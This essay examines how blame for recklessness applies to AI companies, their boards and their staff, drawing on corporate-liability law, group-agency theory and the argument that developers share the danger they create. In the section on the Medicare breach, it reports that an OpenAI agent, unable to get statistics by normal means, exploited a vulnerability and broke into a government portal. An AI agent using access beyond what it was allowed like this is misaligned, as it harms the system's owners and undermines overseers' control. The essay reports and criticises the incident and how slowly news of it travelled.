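Suppose a company is about to release a model. One team has found that the model can break into hospital computers. A second has found that the filter meant to block such requests often fails. A third knows that thousands of customers will get access without anyone checking who they are. Together, these facts mean a stranger could use the model to shut down a hospital. But each team knows only its own fact and gives each of the other two a 5% chance of being true, so it estimates the chance that such an attack is possible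 at about 1 in 400.

General Motors had a problem of this kind with an ignition switch that a compensation fund later linked to 124 deaths. By 2005, some engineers knew that a knock could turn the switch and cut the engine of a moving car. They treated this as an inconvenience because they did not realize that it also disabled the airbags. Other employees were investigating crashes in which airbags had failed to open. According to the lawyer Anton Valukas's 2014 report for the company, a Wisconsin state trooper connected the two problems in 2007. GM had a copy of the trooper's report for years before it recalled the cars.

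If a company knows only what an individual employee has worked out, then GM did not know in 2007 why the airbags were failing. By that standard, a company could avoid knowing about dangers by dividing its work finely enough. But if GM did know, it held a belief that perhaps none of its employees held.

### How the law decides what a company knows

Under the identification doctrine, English judges have traditionally found that a company has a guilty state of mind only if one person at the top, who represents its "directing mind and will", has one. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket had advertised cheap washing powder, run out of it and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper precautions and the fault was another person's. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds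 was "another person", so Tesco was not guilty.

The doctrine favours large companies, because the people at the top are furthest from the work. It also does not let prosecutors combine several people's faults. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain had no light on the bridge to warn him. Captains had asked for such lights, but managers had dismissed the request. The manslaughter case against the ferry company collapsed because the prosecution could not show that any one sufficiently senior person was guilty.

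Parliament has since relaxed the doctrine. From 26 December 2023, a company could be guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager committed it, and a 2026 act extended this to all offences, according to HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*. O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the extension took effect on 29 June 2026 and covers certain foreign companies. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how a substantial part of the organization's activities is run, whatever their job title, according to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026 a significant expansion of corporate criminal liability*. The head of training at an AI company would probably qualify.

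The new rule still depends on one manager committing the offence. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, points out that good compliance procedures are no defence. A company with excellent reporting lines could therefore be guilty because a manager received a warning and ignored it, while a company with no reporting lines could escape liability because the warning never reached a manager.

American federal courts are more willing to add up what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank had failed to report 31 cash withdrawals by a customer, each above the $10,000 reporting threshold. The customer had used several cheques for smaller amounts each time. The trial judge told the jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rules, the bank knew them all. The appeal court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies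 divide up knowledge when they divide up work.

The case is narrower than this suggests. The jury also had to find that the bank broke the law wilfully, and the appeal court pointed to evidence of flagrant indifference and to employees who probably knew the withdrawals had to be reported. The lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that the case was really about deliberate blindness. In 2010 a federal appeal court in Washington refused to let the government combine innocent employees' knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

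Recklessness is even harder to aggregate across people than knowledge. Facts known to three different people can together fully describe a danger, but if each person sees only a 1 in 400 risk, they have not consciously disregarded a large one. The Model Penal Code mostly avoids this problem by basing corporate liability on whether the board or a "high managerial agent" authorized, committed or "recklessly tolerated" the offence.

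Under Australia's federal criminal code, a company can have the fault required for an offence, including recklessness, if its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. The code defines culture to include rules and practices as well as attitudes. Prosecutors have rarely used this test, perhaps because culture is hard to prove.

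| Legal test | Whether the company in the hospital example is at fault |
|---|---|
| Identification doctrine | No, because nobody at the top knew about the danger. |
| UK senior-manager rule | No, unless one senior manager had heard enough to be reckless. |
| US collective knowledge | It knew all three facts, but a court would probably want further evidence of indifference. |
| Australian culture test | Possibly, if its rules and practices led it to release models without comparing what the teams had found. |

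The table assumes that recklessly releasing such a model is a crime, which is far from certain. For moral blame, the Australian test is the most useful because we can apply it without showing, or pretending, that any one person knew everything.

### A board that believes what no director believes

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organizations are agents in their own right. On their account, these organizations have goals, form judgments about the world and act on them, and their judgments can differ from those of their members.

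Suppose a board of three directors must decide whether the hospital model is dangerous to release. They all accept that it is dangerous only if all three teams' findings are correct.

| | The model can break into hospitals | The filter fails | Unchecked customers will get access | Release is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | Yes | No |
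| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote only on whether release is dangerous, they will unanimously say no. But if they vote on each finding and accept what follows, they must conclude that it is dangerous. In 2002 List and Pettit proved more generally that no voting method that treats all members and all propositions alike can guarantee consistent, complete judgments for every combination of consistent individual views. A group that wants to stay consistent must therefore sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject.

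Yes-or-no votes also leave out how likely each director thinks each finding is, which matters because recklessness requires awareness of a risk, not a belief that harm will happen. Suppose each director gives a 90% chance to the findings she accepts and a 10% chance to the one she rejects. If the findings are independent, each director puts the danger at about 8%, which is easily enough to make her reckless if she approves the release for a poor reason. If the directors average their estimates for each finding, each has a 63% chance of being correct, and the board should put the danger at about 25%, roughly three times any member's own estimate.

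This shows that a company can reach a judgment that no individual shares, but only if it has a procedure for doing so. In the original hospital example, nobody put the three findings before the board. List and Pettit's theory is therefore a better reason to ask why the company had no procedure for finding out whether the release was dangerous than to say the company believed it was.

### Whether a company can care

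Companies have no feelings, so quality-of-will accounts seem to exclude them. In "Corporate Crocodile Tears?" (2017), the philosophers Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply that guilt matters mostly for what it does. A guilty person recognizes that she has done wrong, takes this as a reason to apologize and make amends, and tries not to do it again. A company's procedures can make it do the same, even if the individual managers are only following policy.

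Two AI companies might have equally kind managers. At the first, an unanswered safety warning automatically stops a release. At the second, warnings go to an inbox that nobody has to read, and everyone's bonus depends on the launch date. Each manager there might honestly assume that somebody else reads the inbox. Duff's idea of practical indifference does not depend on anyone's feelings, so it fits the second company well.

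Individualists reply that only people can be reckless. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argues that everything a company does comes from people's decisions and actions, so those people are responsible. Lima and Cha (2020), in *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, likewise say that corporations are groups of moral agents, not moral agents by themselves. Alexander and Ferzan's focus on individual choices is consistent with this. On this view, calling the second company indifferent is shorthand for saying that somebody created a bad bonus scheme, or knew about the inbox and left it unread.

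This is convincing when we can identify those people and show what they knew, but less so if the rules developed over twenty years under managers who have since left. Pettit worries that if we never blamed companies, people could organize them so that nobody was to blame for foreseeable harm. An individualist could answer that this is a reason to fine companies, not to think they deserve blame. That seems right, but critics can still say that a company lacks regard for others, as long as they mean something specific about its rules and decisions and do not treat this as proof that everyone who works there is callous.

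### What procedures show

Both sides can therefore look for much the same evidence. A company that takes a danger seriously will make it easy for a warning to reach someone who can act on it. If a warning must pass through five managers, each with a 90% chance of passing it on, it has only a 59% chance of reaching the top. If engineers can also send warnings straight to a safety committee, those warnings no longer depend on all five managers.

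The officials who made the final decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 did not know that engineers had originally recommended against it, according to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching in the cold because rubber seals might fail. Their managers overruled them after other NASA officials objected. The seals failed, and all seven astronauts died.

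Warnings can also fail to spread because people prefer not to discuss them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes research on how Japan's nuclear industry was governed before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. That governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persisted while companies complied with the formal rules. Kierans and colleagues think AI companies could repeat this pattern when they use their most advanced systems internally, where regulators cannot see them.

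Kierans and colleagues recommend that developers record how they decide between safety and other goals, and why. These records would make it easier to find out who knew what. They are weaker evidence of regard for others, because good documentation can also reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get, according to the same paper.

A company also cannot defend poor reporting lines just by saying that its competitors have the same ones. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. An escalation rule for AI incidents is cheaper than a radio and serves much the same purpose, which is to warn people who would otherwise head into danger.

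A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to let employees report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and to pass these reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. This is a useful minimum, but three months is a long time for a company that releases several models a year.

A safety veto is stronger evidence of regard for others than a right to complain, because using it can cost the company money. But its value depends on who holds it. In 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, the officer responsible for ensuring that it followed its own safety policy. A founder has the authority to stop a release but could lose a lot by doing so. Someone with no shares would be easier to trust with the veto, but only if colleagues could not withhold bad results from them.

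### How knowledge of the Medicare breach travelled

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was supposed to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. When it could not get the figures normally, it found a vulnerability and used it to reach internal files. The site held statistics rather than individual medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

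Documents tabled in Australia's parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarizes, show how slowly the news spread.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an Australian government inbox for tip-offs from the public. |
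| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs Medicare find the email during a daily check. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears about the breach. |

For the first 55 days, OpenAI apparently had a record of what its agent had done but no employee who knew about it. The security team found the breach by reviewing "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Even the American doctrine of collective knowledge would not easily cover this, because it combines only what employees know, not what is stored on computers.

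OpenAI still chose to run more agents than people could watch. Joe Benton, the researcher who left Anthropic, told Reuters that if companies continue at this pace, "you can't see the problems fast enough to fix them", the Cyprus Mail reports. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors training in real time. An alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it should not, he said. If OpenAI could have done this cheaply before June, not doing so suggests too little care. As with the Hugging Face attack, the failure would be reckless only if people at OpenAI had already seen the danger.

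The next 29 days are harder to defend, because OpenAI's security team knew about the breach and the Australian government did not. Anyone else who found the same vulnerability could have used it during that time. Kwon said that employees had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to tell their technical counterparts. Similarly, General Motors engineers classified a deadly fault as a convenience issue. People who misclassify a danger may report it to the wrong people without anyone deciding to hide it.

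OpenAI had a better channel available, because Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September. The breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. If Altman knew about it, he missed an obvious chance to tell a government that his company had broken into its systems. If he did not, the company's reporting lines had failed to get the news to its chief executive in the 20 days since his security team recorded it.

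OpenAI apologized on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon later told the hearing the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Apologizing is easy, but OpenAI also changed what it did. KBC reports that the company told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. On Björnsson and Hess's view, corporate remorse would look like this combination of apology and changed conduct.

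The Australian government was also slow. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI's email, and government systems had not detected the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

The breach did little damage, so it mainly shows how quickly warnings move. According to the Cyprus Mail, Amodei worried in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a company that takes 55 days to notice what its agents have done would find out far too late.

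### Secrecy between teams

AI companies often deliberately keep employees from knowing about each other's work. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI staff working on a secret model had to check that colleagues belonged to the project before discussing it in the office. Amodei said in a 2023 interview that Anthropic also limited knowledge of its most valuable technical advances to people who needed it.

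AI companies have good reasons to restrict which employees can see information about their models. A rival or hostile government that stole a dangerous model might use it with fewer safeguards. But the same restrictions can stop the team that knows about a broken filter from learning what the model can do. A careful company could let one group see everything, including results hidden from everyone else. A company that restricts information to protect its secrets but assigns nobody to combine the safety findings is taking better care of its own interests than of the public's.

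Sometimes even the board is left out. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside review had found that the old board did not dismiss Altman in 2023 over concerns about product safety. His reply does not contradict her account of how the directors heard about ChatGPT.

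### Who inside the company is to blame

How much blame each employee deserves depends on what she knew, what she could have done about it and what she would have had to sacrifice to do it. Colleagues do not divide a fixed amount of blame among themselves. If three people push an occupied car over a cliff, each is to blame for the death, and a fourth person pushing would not make the others less to blame.

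An engineer on the filter team may think there is only a 1 in 400 chance that the model will be used to shut down a hospital. If the shutdown would kill 20 people, the expected harm is one-twentieth of a death, or $500,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. Sending a message to the other teams might take him ten minutes. If he thinks of the danger and does not bother to send one, he shows too little concern, even though the risk looks small to him. Alexander and Ferzan blame people for failing to act only if they had a duty to act, but an engineer who accepts responsibility for a safeguard has that duty.

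An engineer who warns his managers and is ignored is much less to blame than one who says nothing. The engineers who argued against launching *Challenger* were not reckless, although they worked on the rocket that exploded. An AI engineer has a weaker defence if he keeps making a model more dangerous after his warnings have failed, because he can still refuse to do that work.

A safety researcher who stays at her company may do a lot of good. If her work reduces the chance of everyone dying from 10% to 9.99%, it prevents 800,000 expected deaths. But if her presence makes the public and her colleagues trust a company that does not deserve it, she might increase the danger more than her work reduces it. She cannot calculate this precisely, but she can ask whether managers have ever delayed a release because of something she found, and whether she would say publicly that a test was inadequate.

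Coxon and Benton left Anthropic, while Evan Hubinger stayed and publicly supported Coxon's warning. Either choice can show regard for others. It would be much harder to defend a researcher who, to keep her job, signed a report calling a system safe when she privately thought it was dangerous.

Companies can pressure employees to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten former employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. Altman apologized and said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares. Such pressure partly excuses an employee who keeps quiet, but it counts against whoever knowingly imposed it.

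A chief executive cannot read every test result, but he decides which results must reach him. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats getting into food in one of its warehouses. The chain had about 36,000 employees, and he said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The court held him responsible because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. The offence did not require recklessness, so the case is a poor guide to how much blame he deserved. But he already knew about rats in another of the company's warehouses, so he had reason to doubt that his system of delegation was working. The heads of AI companies have had the same reason to doubt their own systems of delegation since July 2026.

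Directors know less about daily work than the chief executive, who gives them much of their information, but they are still to blame if they never ask for it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream company after listeria in its products killed three people. Managers had received repeated warnings of contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about such problems. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so their directors have a similar legal duty to try to monitor the main dangers of the business.

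Since September 2024, OpenAI has had a board committee with the power to delay releases. The committee should have heard about the Medicare breach before Astra's launch on 3 September 2026, since the security team had recorded it three weeks earlier. If the members knew and still approved the launch, they would need to explain why an agent breaking into a government website was no reason to wait. Otherwise, before approving another release, they should have found out why nobody had told them.

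## Developers who share the danger they create

Everyone at a frontier AI company, including its board, would die in the worst kind of AI catastrophe, and so would their children. Defenders of the companies often argue that people in this position cannot be undervaluing other people's lives, because no amount of money would be useful to them afterwards.

The defence that a developer shares the danger she creates combines three claims. The first is that she must think the danger is small or the gamble a good one, or she would not risk her own life. The second is that she treats other people no worse than she treats herself. The third is that it is fair to expose others to a danger that she also bears. None of these follows automatically from sharing the danger. A father who drives his children home while drunk shares the danger with them, but he may have badly misjudged the risk, he is not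 taking proper care of his children, and it is hardly fair to them.

### Whether it shows that she thinks the danger is small

Exposing yourself to a danger can be good evidence that you think it is small. In 1953 Jonas Salk injected himself, his wife and their three sons with his new polio vaccine. He could have left his family out, so including them suggested that he believed it was safe. An AI developer can't choose whether to be exposed. If AI kills everyone, it will kill her whether she built it, resigned in protest or never worked in the industry. Coxon, who left, is in as much danger as the colleagues who stayed, so we can learn what a developer believes only from her decision to keep building.

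Even that decision is weak evidence, because one person's work may hardly change their own chance of dying. Suppose a researcher thinks that the chance of everyone dying is 10% if he stays at his company and 9.99% if he leaves. Staying adds 1 in 10,000 to his own risk of death. If he values his life at $10 million, that added risk is equivalent to losing $1,000, while he may earn $1 million a year by staying. Across 8 billion people, the same increase means 800,000 expected deaths. Fear for his own life gives him a reason to avoid only one eight-billionth of that harm. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes similar reasoning among researchers, although Yudkowsky and Soares think it explains less than cynics suppose.

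Many developers also say the danger isn't small. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10% and still works at Anthropic. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. Marks was giving his impression, not survey results, but if he is right, the people with the most influence over the danger are the least likely to dismiss it.

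A developer might instead think the danger is large but worth it. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, one reason people who believe in the danger still work on AI is that a system powerful enough to end humanity is also powerful enough to save it. Sharing the danger fits this belief well, but it also fits less admirable attitudes. In June 2025 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said he had partly reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would not be good for humanity, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

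### Inventors who harmed themselves

Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol, got lead poisoning from the additive in it. In October 1924, after several workers had died making the additive, he washed his hands in it in front of reporters and breathed the fumes for about a minute. He meant this to prove his claim that it was safe, but leaded petrol went on to poison children for decades.

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement gives several more examples. Max Valier, an Austrian who built a rocket car and a rocket plane, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy and suffered from mercury poisoning. The statistician Ronald Fisher, whose work others used to cast doubt on the link between smoking and lung cancer, was a smoker who died of colon cancer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes this last case as uncertain. By its figure,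 long-term smokers get colon cancer 39% more often than non-smokers, which would put the chance that smoking caused Fisher's cancer at only about 28%.

These men are on the list because they were harmed, so we can't use it to estimate how often inventors who expose themselves to danger are right, as Salk was. But it shows that wanting to stay alive does not reliably make clever people careful. Valier's apprentice later developed better safety precautions, but if an AI developer makes the same kind of mistake, there may be nobody left to improve the precautions.

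Midgley, Newton and Fisher are most like the confident developer, because they seem to have persuaded themselves there was no danger. The worried developer knows about the danger, but people also get used to dangers they know about. In the 1950s anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000. For over two decades, the death rate then stayed more than a hundred times higher than it is now, probably because anaesthetists thought the rate was good by the standards of surgery. Anaesthetists and their families have operations too, but this did not lead them to the simple monitoring rules any sooner.

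AI researchers may have become used to high risks. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over 50 years, and a 10% risk of extinction from AI is 10,000 times higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane or a drug. A researcher who hears the figure every week may stop fearing for himself and for others.

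### The taxi driver at the opening bridge

In Häggström's example of the taxi and the opening bridge, the driver shares the danger completely, because he would be in the car with you and your two closest relatives when it made the jump. If you have 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death reduces your life expectancy by nearly five months, and he is proposing to take that risk to save five minutes. He gives his passengers the same weight as himself, but he gives everyone in the car far too little, so equal regard is not enough to clear him of recklessness.

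The driver does at least ask, and if you say no, he waits for the bridge to close and nobody is in danger. If he jumped without asking, he could hardly defend himself by saying that he would have died too. Being willing to risk his own life does not entitle him to risk anyone else's. Even asking would not solve everything. If one of your relatives is a small child, you would be answering for someone who cannot decide for herself, and about 2 billion of the people AI developers put at risk are children.

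The case is much less useful for judging whether a developer's gamble is worth taking, because saving five minutes is such a bad reason to jump. Suppose instead that one of your relatives is having a heart attack, and reaching the hospital five minutes sooner would raise her chance of survival by 5 percentage points. On average, the jump would save 0.05 lives and lose 0.04, since four people would each have a 1% chance of dying. The jump might then be justified, even though the driver is in no more danger than before. Bostrom's comparison of AI with risky surgery in effect makes everyone in the taxi a patient. Even then, the driver should wait if the bridge is about to close and the patients can safely hold on.

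Häggström also points out that the driver's 1% is a known risk, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from AI. He thinks this uncertainty and the vastly greater stakes give developers even more reason for restraint. The point about the stakes is less convincing, because AI's possible benefits are also vastly greater. If a system with a 1% risk of killing everyone could be expected to add a year to each person's life, it would be a much better gamble than the driver's, even though it endangered 8 billion people instead of four.

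The taxi analogy also leaves out competition. An AI developer who stops may expect a competitor to expose the same people to the same danger. Häggström counts this belief, along with commercial pressure, among the likely reasons why developers carry on, but he stresses that an explanation is not automatically an excuse. He compares such behaviour to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Similarly, several companies could race into a disaster that none of them would survive.

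### The same danger and a larger prize

A developer may face the same danger as everyone else but have much more to gain. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left, and a new system has a 10% chance of killing everyone but would otherwise add four years to each person's life. An ordinary person can now expect 90% of 44 years, or 39.6, so she is slightly worse off. If success would make the developer so rich and admired that each year was worth twice as much to him, his prospects would rise to the equivalent of 79 years. He could honestly conclude that the gamble was worth risking his own life, even though it would be a bad one for almost everybody else.

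The real prizes are very large, as the ownership stakes of Anthropic's founders show. Their pledge to give most of that wealth away would make the prize much smaller, but the prospectus describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Even if they honored the pledge, they would still have the fame and the power. Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory", and Häggström thinks that glory and ambition probably motivate Amodei more than money does. Häggström is speculating about Amodei's motives, though, and Amodei might say that he mainly wants to cure diseases.

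Wealth can also make people more careful, because they have more to lose. Bostrom argues that people who are comfortable and secure should prefer a later launch than people who are old, sick or poor should. By that reasoning, a founder with several billion dollars would gain little from another billion and could lose a pleasant life. But most of his money is in shares that could lose much of their value if his company fell behind, so he also has a financial reason not to slow down.

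Sharing the danger would be more convincing evidence of developers' regard for others if they gave up the rewards. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, seems to have said that he and his colleagues would burn their shares to improve humanity's chances. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* asked sarcastically whether they would do so once the share sale had made them rich. Burning shares would not make AI safer, but employees could give them to independent safety researchers, or ask for pay that does not depend on the next launch.

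Only extinction would be equally bad for everyone. In a pandemic or a collapse of the banking system, rich people would fare much better than a farmer in Malawi. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he kept gas masks, antibiotics and gold, and had land on the Californian coast that he could fly to. These preparations might help him in a disaster short of extinction, so the defence that developers share the danger does not cover many of the catastrophes they warn about.

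### Different ages and different tastes for risk

Even if nobody made money from AI, the same gamble would suit some people better than others. In a rich country, an 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance of dying in the next year, and a ten-year-old less than 0.02%. Suppose AI would end all death and a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point. The 80-year-old would have a selfish reason to oppose the delay, but it would make the child much safer.

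A healthy developer in her early forties has perhaps a 0.3% chance of dying within the year, so if she cares only about her own survival, she should also want to wait. If she refuses, she must doubt that the delay would help that much or have some other reason, such as concern for her elderly parents. Bostrom expects such concerns to roughly cancel out, because old people also care about their grandchildren, who have more time to wait.

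People also differ in how much they like to gamble. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. A few might accept much greater risks. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, and the idea of playing repeatedly did not put him off. He would have shared the danger fully, but most people would not want him to make the decision.

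A developer who says that she takes the same risk she imposes on others assumes that they want the same gamble, but people who start risky companies are probably more comfortable with risk than average. Häggström suspects that if you asked ordinary people what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would find the question absurd. He has no poll to support this, but he is right that it would be paternalistic to impose the gamble on them on the grounds that they ought to want it.

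### How far it reduces blame

Under Alexander and Ferzan's theory, sharing the danger does almost nothing to reduce the developer's culpability. Their rule concerns the risks she imposes on other people, and those are the same whether or not she would die too. If she had a safe refuge on Mars but the same beliefs and reasons, she would be exactly as culpable. Her own exposure could matter only as evidence of how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, and it is very little evidence if she has already said the chance is 10%.

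On a quality-of-will account, the refuge would matter, because a developer who arranged her own escape and then exposed everyone else to the danger would show contempt for them. A developer without a refuge avoids that accusation, but she may still care only about herself, even though she would die in a catastrophe too. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how the risk of extinction affects people's impatience, finds that a purely selfish person treats extinction like any other risk of her own death. Someone who cares about later generations has more reason to fear extinction, because her descendants could survive her death but not the end of humanity.

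A more revealing test is therefore whether a developer takes precautions that her own safety would not justify. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $10 to a person who values her own life at $10 million and cares about nobody else's. It is worth $80 billion to a person who values each of 8 billion lives that much. A developer who would give up $1 billion of profit for that reduction is not just protecting herself. Another good sign of regard for others is that she cares about dangers she does not share, such as somebody using her model to shut down a hospital on another continent.

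For those who judge a risk by how it is distributed, a developer who shares the danger can't be accused of keeping herself safe while endangering everyone else. People can still object that they never agreed to the risk and that she will gain more from success than they will. Mountaineers on the same rope can't make either objection, because each of them chose the climb and wants to reach the summit.

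Sharing the danger should therefore count slightly in a developer's favour when we judge her attitude, but it does not help to justify the risk. Similarly, dangerous drivers usually endanger themselves too, but no court thinks that this makes their driving acceptable. A 2008 English sentencing guideline did allow judges to be more lenient if a driver was seriously injured or killed a close friend or relative, but that leniency was for what the driver had suffered, not for having been willing to risk it.
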